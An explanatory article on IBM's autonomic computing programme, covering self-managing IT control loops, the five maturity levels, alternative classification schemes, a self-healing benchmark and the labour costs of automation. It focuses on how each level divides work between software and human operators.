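# Levels of autonomy in self-managing IT systems and the role each leaves to human operators

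## How IT systems manage themselves

A self-managing IT system is a set of computers and programs that configures, repairs, tunes and protects itself within limits that people set. Most IT systems depend on operators for this work. These administrators, network engineers and site reliability engineers set up servers, watch for faults and fix them. By 2001, the industry had been automating parts of the job for decades. For example, storage systems that spread data over several disks could survive the loss of one, and internet protocols routed traffic with little human direction. That year, IBM proposed automating the whole job, under the name autonomic computing.

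Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, presented the idea of self-managing systems to the National Academy of Engineering on 8 March 2001. A month later, the company's server group announced a project, called eLiza at the time, to build self-management into its products. Horn expanded on the idea that October in a manifesto, IBM's *Autonomic Computing*. Computers had become fast and cheap enough, he wrote, and now "the obstacle is complexity." Companies had connected thousands of machines from different makers. A single server could have hundreds of possible configurations, and operators had only minutes or seconds to adjust the whole collection to changing demand.

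IBM's case for self-managing systems rested partly on cost. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, a 2003 overview by Ganek and Corbi in IBM's own journal, cites figures for storage and databases. In an August 2001 interview, the chief technology officer of Fujitsu Softek said the commonly used number was nine dollars spent on managing storage for every dollar spent on the storage itself. In April 2002, the research firm Aberdeen Group found that administration, including tools, training and suppliers' support as well as salaries, could make up 60 to 75 per cent of the cost of owning a database. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the storage ratio is a rule of thumb from an executive whose company sold storage software, and the database share comes from a profile of IBM's own data management tools.

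The third figure was the share of outages caused by operators' mistakes. Ganek and Corbi put it at about 40 per cent, a number they took from a keynote address by the computer scientist David Patterson in January 2002. They attributed the mistakes to systems that had become too hard to understand and to the pressure of having to make decisions in seconds, rather than to the operators' training or ability. All three figures date from after Horn's speech, so they supported a programme that IBM had already begun.

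The manifesto claimed that hundreds of thousands of IT jobs in the United States were vacant and that demand for skilled workers would more than double in six years, but it gave no source for either figure. Horn's historical comparison with telephone switching was more persuasive. AT&T began automating its switching in the 1920s, and the network could then grow without needing ever more switchboard operators.

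Autonomic computing takes its name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, temperature and digestion without conscious effort and so leaves a person free to think about other things. IBM wanted the same freedom for administrators, who would state what the business needed and leave the details to software. In one of the manifesto's scenarios, a computing provider automates over 95 per cent of its administration and keeps its administrators for exceptional problems. The analogy still leaves some decisions to people, since Horn also used the fight-or-flight response, in which the nervous system readies the body but the conscious mind chooses whether to fight or run. The owners of a self-managing computer system must also write down the goals it works towards, which nobody has to do for their own heartbeat.

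IBM divided self-management into four aims. In self-configuration, components set themselves up according to general instructions, and the rest of the system adjusts when a new one joins. In self-healing, the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in its hardware and software. In self-optimisation, it keeps adjusting its settings to run faster or more cheaply; a large database may have hundreds of such settings. In self-protection, it defends itself against attacks and spreading failures, using early warnings to prevent them where it can.

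### The control loop

All four aims rely on the same mechanism, a control loop in which software monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a change, executes the plan and begins again. A thermostat works in a similar but simpler way, comparing a room's temperature with a target and switching the heating on or off to close the gap. IBM calls the software that runs such a loop over a resource an autonomic manager. The resource may be a disk, a database or a group of servers. Sensors report the resource's state to the manager, and effectors let the manager change that state.

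In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs its website on four identical web servers. Each can process 100 page requests a second, and the owners want an average response time of at most a tenth of a second. One evening, traffic rises to 396 requests a second, or 99 for each server.

In the **monitor** step, the autonomic manager collects response times, processor loads and request counts, filters them and combines them into a description of the problem: pages have taken about a second for the last five minutes, and all four servers are close to their limit. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a slide presentation by the strategy director of IBM's programme, calls this description a symptom. The manager then passes the symptom to the next step.

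**Analyse.** The manager now has to establish whether anything should change. Slow pages have several possible causes, and if the database were the bottleneck, extra web servers would only send it more queries. In the shop the database has capacity to spare and the web servers do not. A queuing model, which estimates how long requests wait as a server fills up, can put a number on the shortage. In the simplest such model, a server that can process μ requests a second and receives λ of them has an average response time of

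1 / (μ − λ) seconds.

A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 99 has a response time of 1/(100 − 99), or one second. To meet the target of a tenth of a second, no server may receive more than 90. Five servers would be enough for the present load, at about 79 requests a second each. If a forecast based on past evenings puts traffic at 500 requests a second within the hour, however, five servers would have no slack and their queues would keep growing, while six would respond in about 0.06 seconds. The analysis therefore shows a need for two more servers, bringing the total to six.

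**Plan.** The manager creates or selects a sequence of actions. Here, it plans to start two machines, install the shop's software, test them and then connect them to the load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers. It connects them last because a server that receives requests before its software is ready will return errors.

**Execute.** The manager carries out the plan through the effectors. On its next pass, the loop measures response times again to check whether the change worked.

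All four steps use shared knowledge, such as the owners' rules, a map of which machines depend on which, and a record of earlier faults. Telford's slides include a symptom database, a file that matches patterns in error logs to known remedies. Customers could add to it from their own experience.

IBM's manifesto noted that designers would have to decide how often a system acts and how long it can wait for an action to take effect, because both affect stability. If the shop's new servers need three minutes to start and the loop repeats every thirty seconds, a crude manager will detect the same slow pages six times and order two servers each time. The shop ends up with twelve new servers when it needed only two, and the manager then starts removing them.

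IBM was already selling something close to this example. Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* (2004) describes Tivoli Monitoring for Transaction Performance, which worked with the workload software on IBM's mainframe-class servers. The two tracked how long transactions took and could allocate more servers when performance fell.

### Where a person can stand in the loop

Software need not run every step. The table shows six points at which an operator of the shop's website could take part.

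| What the operator does | In the web-server example | What is left to software |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | Watches charts of load and response time, and does the rest by hand | Collecting and displaying measurements |
| Diagnoses | Works out that the web servers, and not the database, are short of capacity | Reporting the symptom |
| Chooses | Decides between adding servers and turning off a demanding page feature | Finding the cause and listing remedies |
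| Approves | Accepts or rejects a finished plan to add two servers | Preparing the plan, then carrying it out if the operator agrees |
| Executes | Starts the two servers and connects them | Recommending the change |
| Sets policy | Fixes the response target and the maximum number of servers in advance | All four steps of the loop |

An operator can also combine these roles. *Sharing System Management Responsibility with an Autonomic Manager* (Britton, Butler and colleagues, 2007), an IBM patent application, describes an arrangement in which one program monitors, a person analyses and plans at a console, and a second program executes the plan. Administrators can also restrict a fully capable autonomic manager to monitoring and posting its findings to a console. Even after handing over the whole loop, they can require the manager to submit plans for approval, or take back the kinds of event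 that need a person to recognise patterns.

A system's authority is what it may do without a new human decision, which is separate from what it is able to do. Advisory automation recommends a change and leaves the decision to a person, while closed-loop automation makes the change without a new human decision. The distinction does not depend on how much of the work the software performs. For example, a program that detects slow pages, plans the remedy and starts the servers is still advisory if a person must click to approve the plan first.

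In a doctoral thesis from Munich, *Engineering of IT Management Automation along Task Analysis, Loops, Function Allocation*, König (2010) compared IBM's four-step loop with others from engineering, business and medicine and found that it lacked a step for deciding. König added one between plan and execute, and regarded it as the main key to switching between levels of automation. Because the decision is a separate step, a company can give it to an operator during a risky week and to software afterwards without changing the rest of the loop.

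Operators have reasons to keep control. *Practical Autonomic Computing* (2006), a white paper Enterprise Management Associates wrote for IBM, called IT staff notoriously cautious about systems that act by themselves, and considered that caution justified. Software that makes decisions very fast can do a great deal of damage, and engineers then have to handle the complaints and make the repairs. The white paper recommended involving IT staff in choosing and testing the products, so that they could build up trust before delegating anything.

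### Policy, scope and rollback

Operators who stop approving individual changes still govern the automation through policy, the rules and goals they set for it. Telford's slides break a policy into four parts: what it applies to, when it takes effect, how much it is worth to the business if it competes with other policies, and what should happen. His example applies to one type of server and requires a restart when an application stops. A policy can also set a goal without specifying how to reach it, such as the shop's target of a tenth of a second. Such targets often come from a service-level agreement (SLA), which states the response time, availability or other standard by which customer and provider will judge a service.

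Writing policies carries its own risk. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake people make in specifying goals. Such mistakes would be hard to trace because a policy affects the system only indirectly. If the shop's owners set a response target but forget to cap the number of servers, a flood of fake requests could cause the autonomic manager to add machines all night. Automation may therefore replace many small operator errors, the kind to which IBM attributed 40 per cent of outages, with fewer mistakes that have much wider effects.

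Scope is the part of an IT estate that a control loop covers, from one setting of one component to a whole business service. It varies independently of authority. For example, a loop may resize a single memory cache with no human involvement while operators run everything around it by hand. UMBC ebiquity's *Establishing a Flexible Balance Between Humans and Autonomic Managers* (2004), the abstract of a talk on IBM's administration console, puts progress towards closed loops on one axis and progress from sub-components to business solutions on another. Claims about self-management are hard to interpret without knowing their scope. Telford, for instance, told Nextgov that existing products could reach the top two of IBM's five maturity levels "in certain parts of the IT infrastructure".

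Self-management also depends heavily on rollback, which means undoing a change and returning the system to its earlier state. Kephart and Chess imagine an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. Diagnostic software then works out which of the three caused the fault and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes it. Some changes are much easier to undo than others. The shop can disconnect a surplus web server in moments but cannot recall an order it has already shipped, so a closed loop is much safer for adding servers than for shipping orders.

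Kephart and Chess expected the move to self-management to take many years. Software would at first only gather information for administrators, and later it would advise them. As the technology improved and people trusted it more, it would make and carry out lower-level decisions, leaving people with fewer, broader ones. IBM divided the same progression into five maturity levels. A ten-level scale that began with the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank grades how a person and a computer divide a decision. Both scales raise the question of what work each level leaves to operators. A separate, factual question is whether the systems companies run have moved past giving advice.

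## IBM's five levels and the work each leaves to staff

Ganek and Corbi took the five maturity levels from two IBM white papers of October 2002. IBM intended the levels as a route a company could follow without replacing all its existing equipment. *IBM Global Services and Autonomic Computing* has a figure showing what the system and the staff do at each level, and *Autonomic Computing Concepts* has a table of the processes, tools, skills and measures that go with each level. The table below combines the two.

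| Level | What the system does | What staff do | Skills they need | How the company judges the IT department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Produces separate data for each component | Set up, monitor, repair and replace each component by hand | Deep knowledge of particular platforms, spread over many sites | Time to fix problems and finish tasks, if it measures anything |
| 2. Managed | Gathers data from many systems onto a few consoles | Analyse the combined data and act on it | A mix of skill levels, with a central team assigning problems to specialists | System availability; time to close trouble tickets and work requests |
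| 3. Predictive | Links data from several components, recognises patterns and recommends actions | Approve the recommendations and start the actions | Knowledge across platforms, workload management, some business processes | Availability of business systems, SLA attainment, customer satisfaction |
| 4. Adaptive | Monitors, links data and acts, guided by SLAs | Manage performance against SLAs | Setting service objectives for each resource and analysing their effect on the business | Response time of business systems, SLA attainment, customer satisfaction, contribution to business success |
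| 5. Autonomic | Manages all components together under business rules and policies | Concentrate on business needs, and change the objectives when those needs change | Cost-benefit analysis, performance modelling, financial tools | Business success, competitiveness of SLA figures, responsiveness to the business |

Ganek and Corbi saw level 1 as the starting point for most IT departments. A company at that level regards IT as a cost and would rather pay for labour as needed than invest in central tools.

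The measures in the last column affect which repairs staff choose to make. Suppose a server fails ten times in a month and an operator restarts it within minutes each time. At level 2, managers measure how quickly staff close trouble tickets, the records of individual faults, so each restart counts as a success. At level 4, they measure the response times customers get, and the same month looks bad. The company already judges its IT department on SLAs at level 3, one level before software begins to act on them.

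One entry, for level 2 skills, varies between editions. In Ganek and Corbi's table, it describes a way of organising people more than a skill. IBM's *Konzepte für Autonomic Computing* (2003), a German counterpart of the concepts paper, instead lists knowledge of several platforms and management tools. Enterprise Management Associates printed much the same wording in 2006.

### One fault at five levels

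In an example from Ganek and Corbi, a company's business software runs on an application server that keeps freezing for several seconds at a time because its memory caches are too small. No customer transactions go through during these freezes, which cost the company thousands of dollars. Ganek and Corbi described only the automated response, but the same fault would give an operator very different work at each level.

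At the basic level, the operator may first hear about the freezes from customers. The operator then logs on to the web server, the application server and the database in turn, using a different tool for each, and compares the records by hand. At the managed level, one console shows data from all three machines, and a central team passes the problem to a specialist. The specialist spends less time collecting evidence but still has to find the cause and choose a remedy.

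At the predictive level, software connects the freezes with the cache settings and recommends larger caches. The operator must now judge whether the diagnosis is plausible, whether the machine has enough spare memory and whether it is safe to make the change now, before starting it. IBM listed "reduced dependency on deep skills" as a benefit of this level. That is doubtful for difficult faults, because an operator who could not have diagnosed the freeze has little basis for rejecting a wrong recommendation.

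Ganek and Corbi's own version of the story matches the adaptive level. The software compares live data with records of earlier problems, anticipates the freeze, resets the caches without interrupting the service and afterwards sends the administrator a report of what it did. The operator's regular work is to check that the service meets its SLA and, when it does not, to find out why.

At the autonomic level, the software also needs policies based on the business's priorities. If the sales and payroll systems compete for the same memory on the last day of the month, a policy must determine which comes first. Staff set these policies and revise them as the company's priorities change.

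At the top two levels, automation takes over routine repairs but still leaves staff some rare, difficult technical work. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, noted that administrators would still have to intervene when hardware failed or needed a major upgrade. They would then have to see quickly what the system was doing and why, so designers could not simply hide its inner workings. Fink and Frincke (2007), in *Autonomic Computing: Freedom or Threat?*, expected companies to need fewer expert troubleshooters as the technology improved, but always to need some.

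Writing policy is also difficult. One kind of policy is a rule that names an event, a condition and an action. In Huebscher and McCann's example, software adds web servers when response times on 95 per cent of them exceed two seconds and spare machines are available. Two such rules can conflict. One may require more machines for the web servers while another requires more for the application servers, when there are too few for both. The conflict may appear only when the system is running, so somebody has to decide beforehand which group has priority. Another kind of policy states only a goal, such as a response time under two seconds. It divides all outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so when the software cannot reach an acceptable outcome, it has no way to pick the least bad of the others.

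Business policies can also fail because their writers leave something out. Fink and Frincke, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, imagined a shop whose software buys its internet capacity. The policy is to spend as little as possible while covering the peak demand predicted from the previous seven days. This works in an ordinary week but fails at the start of the holiday season, when demand jumps above the previous week's level. Fink and Frincke expected administrators to become translators between managers, who understand the business, and machines, which carry out instructions. An administrator who knows when the shop is busiest would catch the mistake, which helps explain why business knowledge takes up more and more of IBM's skills column.

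### What would carry a company from advice to action

In IBM's description, staff approve and start the actions the system recommends until level 4, when the system begins to act on its own. IBM said that moving from level 3 to level 4 required better technology and people who had become "more comfortable with the advice and predictive power" of the systems, in Ganek and Corbi's words. IBM's *Technische Aspekte des Autonomic Computing* (2002), a German white paper on its Tivoli management software, also says that level 4 depends on staff having grown used to the recommendations.

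Kephart and Chess relied on the same two conditions in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, where they wrote of people's growing "faith" in automation. The first three stages of their sequence, in which the system gathers information, then gives advice, then acts on lower-level decisions, correspond to IBM's levels 2 to 4. The last stage, in which people make fewer and broader decisions, resembles level 5. They included no equivalent of level 1 because their account begins with the first automated functions.

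IBM graded the state of a whole IT department, including its tools, skills and targets, while Kephart and Chess described a change in the decisions people make. When a person decides that the shop's pages must load quickly, the software turns that into many smaller decisions about servers, memory and network routes, and carries them out. People still make decisions at the end of Kephart and Chess's sequence, but each decision has more consequences, and the person who makes it sees fewer of them directly.

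Neither account includes a test for when people have good reason to trust the software. Suppose it makes 200 recommendations in three months and operators accept 196. They will probably feel comfortable with it, but whether it should act alone depends largely on the other four. The company can let it act alone if those would have delayed a report by a minute, but not if one would have deleted customers' records. The 196 acceptances are also weak evidence if the operators approved the recommendations without checking them.

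In *Konzepte*, IBM told customers that they could not shift the burden of administration simply by buying new products, and that they would have to build up the expertise to change their processes. According to Enterprise Management Associates, a policy often starts as a technical version of a defined manual process. A department that has documented how it handles a freezing server, as IBM expected at level 2, therefore has a first draft of the rule that software could follow at level 4.

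Staff might resist even a system that gives good advice. Fink and Frincke cited a 2006 conference panel at which Kumar Goswami named three possible barriers: lack of trust in the system, loss of hands-on control, and administrators' fear for their jobs. A long run of correct recommendations can reduce distrust, but it does not restore hands-on control and may make the fear of redundancy worse. Fink and Frincke considered that fear unfounded for administrators willing to give up control of low-level settings and learn the business. They expected the total number of administrators not to fall, because companies were installing ever more machines.

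### Minimal or balanced interaction

IBM changed its description of people's role in level 4. The 2003 figure gives the level's benefit as "IT agility and resiliency with minimal human interaction", and the German white paper of October 2002 gives the same benefit. *The Autonomic Computing Vision* (Telford, 2004), presented on 14 April 2004, instead lists "balanced human/system interaction". The division of labour stayed the same, with the system monitoring, correlating data and taking action, and staff managing performance against SLAs.

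Telford did not explain the new wording on the slide, but his next slide suggests a reason. It compares autonomic computing with four decades of camera design. In the 1970s, photographers advanced the film with a lever, focused by turning a ring on the lens, and set the shutter and iris by hand. Over the following decades, motors and automatic settings took over these tasks. Telford concluded that "user control has increased", because photographers gained choices such as single shots, rapid series and moving pictures. On this view, automation and human control can grow together, as long as control means choosing the result rather than operating each part.

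Photographers can spot automation's mistakes more easily than IT operators can. A photographer sees a bad picture at once and can take another, but an operator may not connect a slow service on Friday with a setting that software changed on Tuesday. Balancing automation with human control therefore requires a way for people to inspect the automation and take back control.

A 2006 patent application by Britton and colleagues at IBM (published in 2007) describes a "manual manager", which consists of a person and a console. They wanted it to use the same connections as an autonomic manager, so that a server would respond the same way to either. A company could then move a task from a person to software, or back, without rebuilding the system around it. The software could also ask the person for help, and an autonomic manager could even monitor and control a manual one. The inventors wanted the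 company to be able to keep adjusting the balance between manual and autonomic management as its workloads and policies changed.

In their 2008 summary of IBM's model, Huebscher and McCann still described level 4 as the stage at which the system minimises human interaction.

### Three axes in place of one

A single scale does not work well for a company that automates some tasks fully and others hardly at all. In one version of the online shop, software resizes the database's memory cache without human approval, and people run everything else by hand. In another, software monitors the whole ordering service, from web page to payment, and recommends remedies that operators approve. The cache software fits level 4 because it acts on its own, and the ordering software fits level 3 because it only makes recommendations, but the first shop leaves far more work to its staff.

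IBM's later adoption model separates the things that the single scale combines. An IBM developer outlined its three axes in the abstract of a talk in November 2004, which UMBC ebiquity published:

- **Loop closure** describes how much of the control loop software performs without a person.
- **Scope** runs from sub-components to business solutions.
- **Service flow** distinguishes the kinds of IT work to which a company applies the automation.

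IBM described a similar range of scope before presenting the three axes together. In the German paper on Tivoli software, IBM distinguished single resources such as a server, groups of resources such as a cluster of servers, and business solutions such as an online auction. IBM (2004) used the same three tiers in a lecture, with server farms and storage pools as examples of groups. A loop with a wider scope must account for more. Software that manages one database can restart it on technical grounds alone, but software that manages an auction must also check whether bidding is about to close.

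Service flow matters because a single fault passes through several kinds of work. A diagram of typical IT processes in IBM's German paper shows a fault starting with a customer's call to the helpdesk, where staff record the details and try to resolve it. If they cannot, the fault goes to problem management, where someone diagnoses the cause. The remedy may then require a formal change, which staff assess, test, carry out and review. A company could let software open and sort the helpdesk's tickets while people kept control of every change to the live system. That company has no obvious level on the single scale, but with three axes it can state that it has closed the loop for incoming reports and kept it open for changes.

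The speaker at UMBC had worked on IBM's administration console for two years and gave it a role along all three axes. People would use it to delegate activities to autonomic managers, oversee them and occasionally take back control. The axes are therefore more useful than the five levels for working out what operators do. An IT manager can use them to ask which tasks, on which machines, still need a person's decision.

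### "Too narrow" and "too vague"

Huebscher and McCann, computer scientists at Imperial College London, objected that the five-level model was "too narrow" because it focused on traditional business support systems, and that the differences between levels were "too vague" to describe the variety of self-management the two had found.

Their survey supports the criticism that IBM's levels are too narrow. It includes a project by DARPA, the American military research agency, to build radios for soldiers that pass messages from one to the next and find new routes as people move. It also covers NASA spacecraft, which must make some decisions themselves because signals take too long to travel to Earth and back. These systems manage themselves in difficult conditions, but they have no IT department with trouble tickets and customer satisfaction scores, so most of IBM's table cannot apply to them.

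The boundaries between the levels are vague in IBM's own descriptions. Ganek and Corbi's table lists load balancing and automated software installation among the tools of level 2, and the automation of some repetitive tasks at level 3. A load balancer acts without human approval, so closed-loop automation is already present at level 2, although IBM defined level 4 as the one where the system takes action. The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is also unclear. Ganek and Corbi reserve business policy for level 5 in their figure, but in their text business policies and priorities already guide the system at level 4.

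IBM (2003) added to the confusion with an analogy in a brief for executives. It compared the progress of automation to home heating, from a timer that switches the heat on at a fixed hour, to a thermostat that senses the temperature, to a house that adjusts itself to the evenings when its owner plays tennis. The analogy ranks systems by how much information they use about their surroundings, but the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on what they may do without approval, and a system can rank high on one measure and low on the other. The timer, for example, is the most primitive of the three but acts without any human decision.

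This vagueness mattered in practice because IBM's consultants used the levels to assess customers' readiness, and IBM later based a benchmark's scoring on them.

Huebscher and McCann proposed four categories instead, which they called elements of autonomicity and not levels:

- **Support** covers work on one part of a system that improves the whole. They put a self-tuning component of IBM's DB2 database here, which improves the way the database plans its searches.
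- **Core** means that self-management drives the main application from end to end, but without higher-level human goals such as SLAs. An example is software that changes how it encodes video as the network slows down.
- **Autonomous** systems adapt to their surroundings to avoid failure, but do not measure their own performance and adjust how they work to meet a performance goal. NASA's Pathfinder mission to Mars belongs here.
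- **Autonomic** systems take account of human goals such as business aims or SLAs, and adapt in the light of their own performance. This category includes software that moves servers between the layers of a large website to improve its overall speed.

They also suggested a possible fifth category, "closed-loop", for systems that rewrite their own decision rules based on how well the old ones worked. This requirement is much stronger than that of ordinary closed-loop automation, which may never change its rules.

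Huebscher and McCann's categories cover spacecraft and sensor networks, and they distinguish self-management that supports an application from self-management that runs it. The boundaries between the categories are not obviously sharper than those between IBM's levels. Huebscher and McCann admitted that some of their classifications were highly subjective. They also equated their autonomic category with IBM's level 5, although the category includes systems guided by SLAs, and IBM had placed such systems at level 4.

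Huebscher and McCann's alternative, a scheme of four categories, has a larger gap in its coverage of operators. It leaves out all work at IBM's levels 1 to 3 because their survey was about self-managing systems. The scheme therefore has no category for software that recommends a change and waits for approval, and none of its categories specifies what staff do.

They did not discuss the three-axis model, which only partly resolves their objections. It helps most with vagueness. Because it separates loop closure from scope, it can distinguish the self-adjusting cache from the ordering service that only gives advice. A load balancer at level 2 is also no longer an anomaly, because it is a closed loop of small scope. But the degree of loop closure does not capture the difference between levels 4 and 5, which lies mainly in the kind of policy that people write. The model does little to resolve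 the objection about narrowness, because scope still ends at a business solution and the service flows are still the work of an IT department.

That narrowness is a minor problem when discussing the people who run business systems. The remaining vagueness matters more, especially around level 3, where IBM combined approving an action and initiating it into a single step. An operator who must click before anything happens has a different job from one who has ten minutes to stop a change that will otherwise go ahead, and Sheridan's ten-level scale puts these arrangements on separate levels.

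## How far IBM's plan got

In June 2003, Alan Ganek, IBM's vice president of autonomic computing, told the trade magazine eWeek when he expected each of the top three maturity levels to become common. *IBM Branches Out* (Taft, 2003) reported his estimates, and the last column of the table counts forward from the interview.

| Level | Ganek's forecast in June 2003 | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
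| 3. Predictive | Much broader coverage of system components in a year and a half to two years | End of 2004 to mid-2005 |
| 4. Adaptive | Broad coverage in another three to five years | Mid-2006 to mid-2008 |
| 5. Autonomic | Four, five, six years and beyond | Mid-2007 to mid-2009, or later |

Ganek was forecasting how much of a company's equipment would work at a given level. Telford made a more modest claim to Nextgov in March 2004, that existing products could reach levels 4 and 5 in parts of the infrastructure. His example was software that adds servers when transactions slow down, which IBM planned to extend from its mainframe-class machines to other server lines later that year. His claim is compatible with Ganek's forecast, because a few closed loops fall far short of broad coverage.

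### What customers had

In October 2004, three years after Horn's manifesto, most customers had yet to see the main benefits, according to *IBM Pushes IT Automation* (Musich, 2004). IBM's showcase was the appliance maker Whirlpool, which saved a million dollars a year with IBM's identity software because users could reset their own passwords instead of calling the helpdesk. Whirlpool was still waiting for IBM's tools to work with its SAP business software before it could take on the more ambitious task of moving computing capacity to where demand was highest. Ganek conceded that true autonomic capability with the Tivoli tools was so far available only for applications running on WebSphere, another IBM product.

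IBM measured its progress by counting features. It claimed 415 autonomic features in some 50 products in October 2004, and Enterprise Management Associates gave the total as more than 450 features in over 70 products in January 2006. These counts are a poor measure of maturity, since a feature that draws a chart counts as much as one that restarts a server. The white paper's most striking result came from one of the less advanced tools, a program that collects events from different log files, links them and displays them to an administrator, who still decides what to do. IBM's services division had used it to cut the time spent diagnosing faults by 80 per cent at some locations.

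A survey of more than 150 IT professionals, reported in Enterprise Management Associates' press release *EMA Releases First Research Report on the State of Autonomic Computing* (2006), gives a rough idea of how far customers had adopted the technology. The release is dated January 2006 but probably appeared a year later, since it looks back on the whole of 2006 and advertises an event in January 2007. The survey found that 28 per cent of executives and 42 per cent of technical staff had no familiarity with autonomic computing. After the researchers explained the term, only 19 per cent of executives and 31 per cent of technical staff said their organisation used even one autonomic capability. Over 80 per cent of both groups said they would be willing to use one in future, so opposition in principle was probably not the obstacle.

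InformationWeek's *IBM Launches 'Next Wave' Of Autonomic Computing*, a later, undated interview with Telford, IBM's head of autonomic computing, reports his count of over 500 features in more than 100 products and services. The additions he announced mostly gave managers better information, such as each department's use of computing resources. A recent gauge for mainframes showed their energy use. Managers would use this information to set policies for running the whole data centre, which Telford called "the next phase of autonomic computing". He was therefore still describing business policy, the defining feature of level 5, as something to come.

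### A benchmark for self-healing

IBM's researchers also built a benchmark to measure maturity directly, which Brown and Redlin described in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Self-Healing Autonomic Systems* (2005). It disrupts a working system in 30 ways, including component shutdowns, lost data, exhausted resources, surges in load, operator errors and failed restarts. The system runs a simulated online business with manufacturing, supply-chain and stock-control functions, spread across web, application, messaging and database servers.

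The benchmark injects one disturbance at a time. Each disturbance has a fixed-length slot that begins with normal running and allows time for recovery. If the system cannot detect or repair the fault, the benchmark software waits for a set period and then runs a script that reproduces what an operator would have done.

Brown and Redlin calculated two scores for each disturbance. The healing score is the number of requests the system completes successfully in a slot with the disturbance, divided by the number it completes in an undisturbed slot. The maturity score comes from a 90-question survey about how automated the response to each disturbance was. A response earns 0 points if it is basic, 1 if managed, 2 if predictive, 4 if adaptive and 8 if autonomic. Weighted averages over all the disturbances give two summary scores between 0 and 1.

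Brown and Redlin tried the benchmark on two systems. The first, which had no autonomic functions, scored 0.79 for healing and 0.15 for maturity. The second, which included a set of management technologies that IBM was evaluating, scored 0.83 and 0.22. They called the improvement small but measurable. It came from better handling of component shutdowns, while the self-healing software mishandled some other kinds of disturbance and left the system worse off. They did not name the technologies or report how much scores varied between runs, so it is hard to know how meaningful the 0.04 gain in healing is.

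A system with no autonomic functions could score 0.79 for healing because the score includes the work of the simulated operator. Joyce Coleman and colleagues at IBM gave typical timings for a later version of the benchmark in a chapter of *Dependability Benchmarking for Computer Systems* (Kanoun and Spainhower, 2008). They counted requests for 40 minutes from the start of the disturbance. Suppose a database stops, the simulated operator restarts it after eight minutes, and the service then runs normally. The system completes 32 of the 40 minutes' worth of requests and scores 0.80 for healing, although it did nothing to heal itself. If staff also had to find the fault and work out the remedy unaided, the system's maturity score for that disturbance is 0.

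Coleman and colleagues warned against reading the healing score as availability. Every slot in the benchmark includes a failure, whereas a real database might stop once a month. Losing eight minutes in a 30-day month would leave it available 99.98 per cent of the time.

A company can also raise the healing score by buying spare machines. Brown and Redlin required testers to report such resources but did not yet deduct their cost. Neither score fully distinguished a system that repairs a failed component from one that only works around it and may have no spares left for the next failure.

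### What a maturity score of 0.22 means

Brown and Redlin gave the points for each level and the range of the final score, but not how they converted one to the other. The simplest assumption is that they divided the points by 8, the maximum. The table shows the resulting scores, along with those that five evenly spaced levels would produce.

| Level | Points | Score, assuming division by 8 | Score with equal steps |
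|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Managed | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Predictive | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Autonomic | 8 | 1 | 1 |

On that assumption, a system that only recommended remedies would score 0.25. Both of IBM's test systems averaged less. The first earned about 1.2 points per disturbance and the second about 1.8, placing them between the managed and predictive levels.

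A system can average below 0.25 and still fix some problems on its own. For example, two imaginary systems might each face 30 equally weighted disturbances. The first fixes six by itself (the autonomic level), gathers data on five (the managed level) and leaves the other 19 to staff. It earns 48 + 5 = 53 of a possible 240 points, or 0.22. The second never acts, but it recommends remedies for 23 disturbances and gathers data on the other seven. It earns 46 + 7 = 53 points, so its average is also 0.22. Operators of the first system would have to deal with 24 disturbances, while operators of the second would have to deal with all 30 but would have advice on 23.

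The tie depends on the doubling of points. From level 3 upwards, each step adds as many points as all the steps below it combined, and Brown and Redlin offered no evidence that the benefit grows to match. With equal steps, the system that never acts would score 0.44 and the one that repairs six faults by itself only 0.24. The doubling also gives 2 points for the move from recommending to acting, which takes a decision away from the operator, but 4 for the move from adaptive to autonomic, which mainly changes the kind of policy that guides the software.

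Brown and Redlin themselves wanted a finer and more objective measure, because most systems of the time were clustered at the bottom of the scale. The later version of the benchmark added a half-point grade between basic and managed. Software that pages an administrator about a problem and explains how to fix it was particularly awkward to test. *Quantitative measurement of the autonomic capabilities of computing systems*, an IBM patent application, called this arrangement predominant in, for example, many database systems. If the benchmark always waits the same time before simulating the operator's response, a clear message with the right remedy saves no time.

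The maturity scores are weak evidence against Ganek's expectation that predictive functions would be much more widespread by mid-2005, because they describe two test systems in a laboratory, not the systems customers had installed.

### When automation costs more than it saves

Brown and Redlin hoped eventually to express maturity as a sum of money, including the cost of the human work that remained. In June 2005, Brown and Hellerstein argued in *Reducing the Cost of IT Operations* that automation could increase that cost, because it creates work of its own.

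One example is installing software on servers. An administrator working by hand obtains the software and then, for each server, checks that it meets the requirements, configures the installer, runs it and deals with any errors. An automated system takes over most of the work on each server, but people must now maintain that system and turn the administrator's procedure into a tested package that it can follow. The administrator still chooses the package, starts the process and responds when it fails, possibly on many servers at once.

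In the data centres that Brown and Hellerstein studied, 19 per cent of requested installations failed. At least 7 per cent of installations failed because of how staff had configured the automation, a cause that does not exist when people do the work by hand.

Whether the extra work pays off depends on how often a company can reuse the package. If preparing the automation takes F hours, and each server takes M hours by hand or A hours with automation, then automation saves labour only when the number of servers, N, satisfies

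N > F / (M − A).

Brown and Hellerstein reported that preparing a complex software package for automated installation could take more than 100 hours. From their review of the data, they estimated that installation took 10 to 20 hours per server by hand, while automated installation took 1 to 5 hours, mostly to recover from errors. If preparation takes 100 hours, the point at which automation starts to save time is between just over 5 servers (100/(20 − 1)) and 20 servers (100/(10 − 5)). It is just over 8 servers at the middle of both ranges, 15 hours by hand and 3 with automation. At those rates, five servers would take 75 hours by hand and 115 with automation, including preparation, while 15 servers would take 225 hours by hand and 145 with automation.

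A quarter of the packages went to fewer than 15 servers before becoming obsolete. Brown and Hellerstein concluded that 15 to 30 per cent of the automated installations might have been cheaper by hand. But their data counted packages, not installations. A package that reaches few servers accounts for few installations, so the true share was probably smaller.

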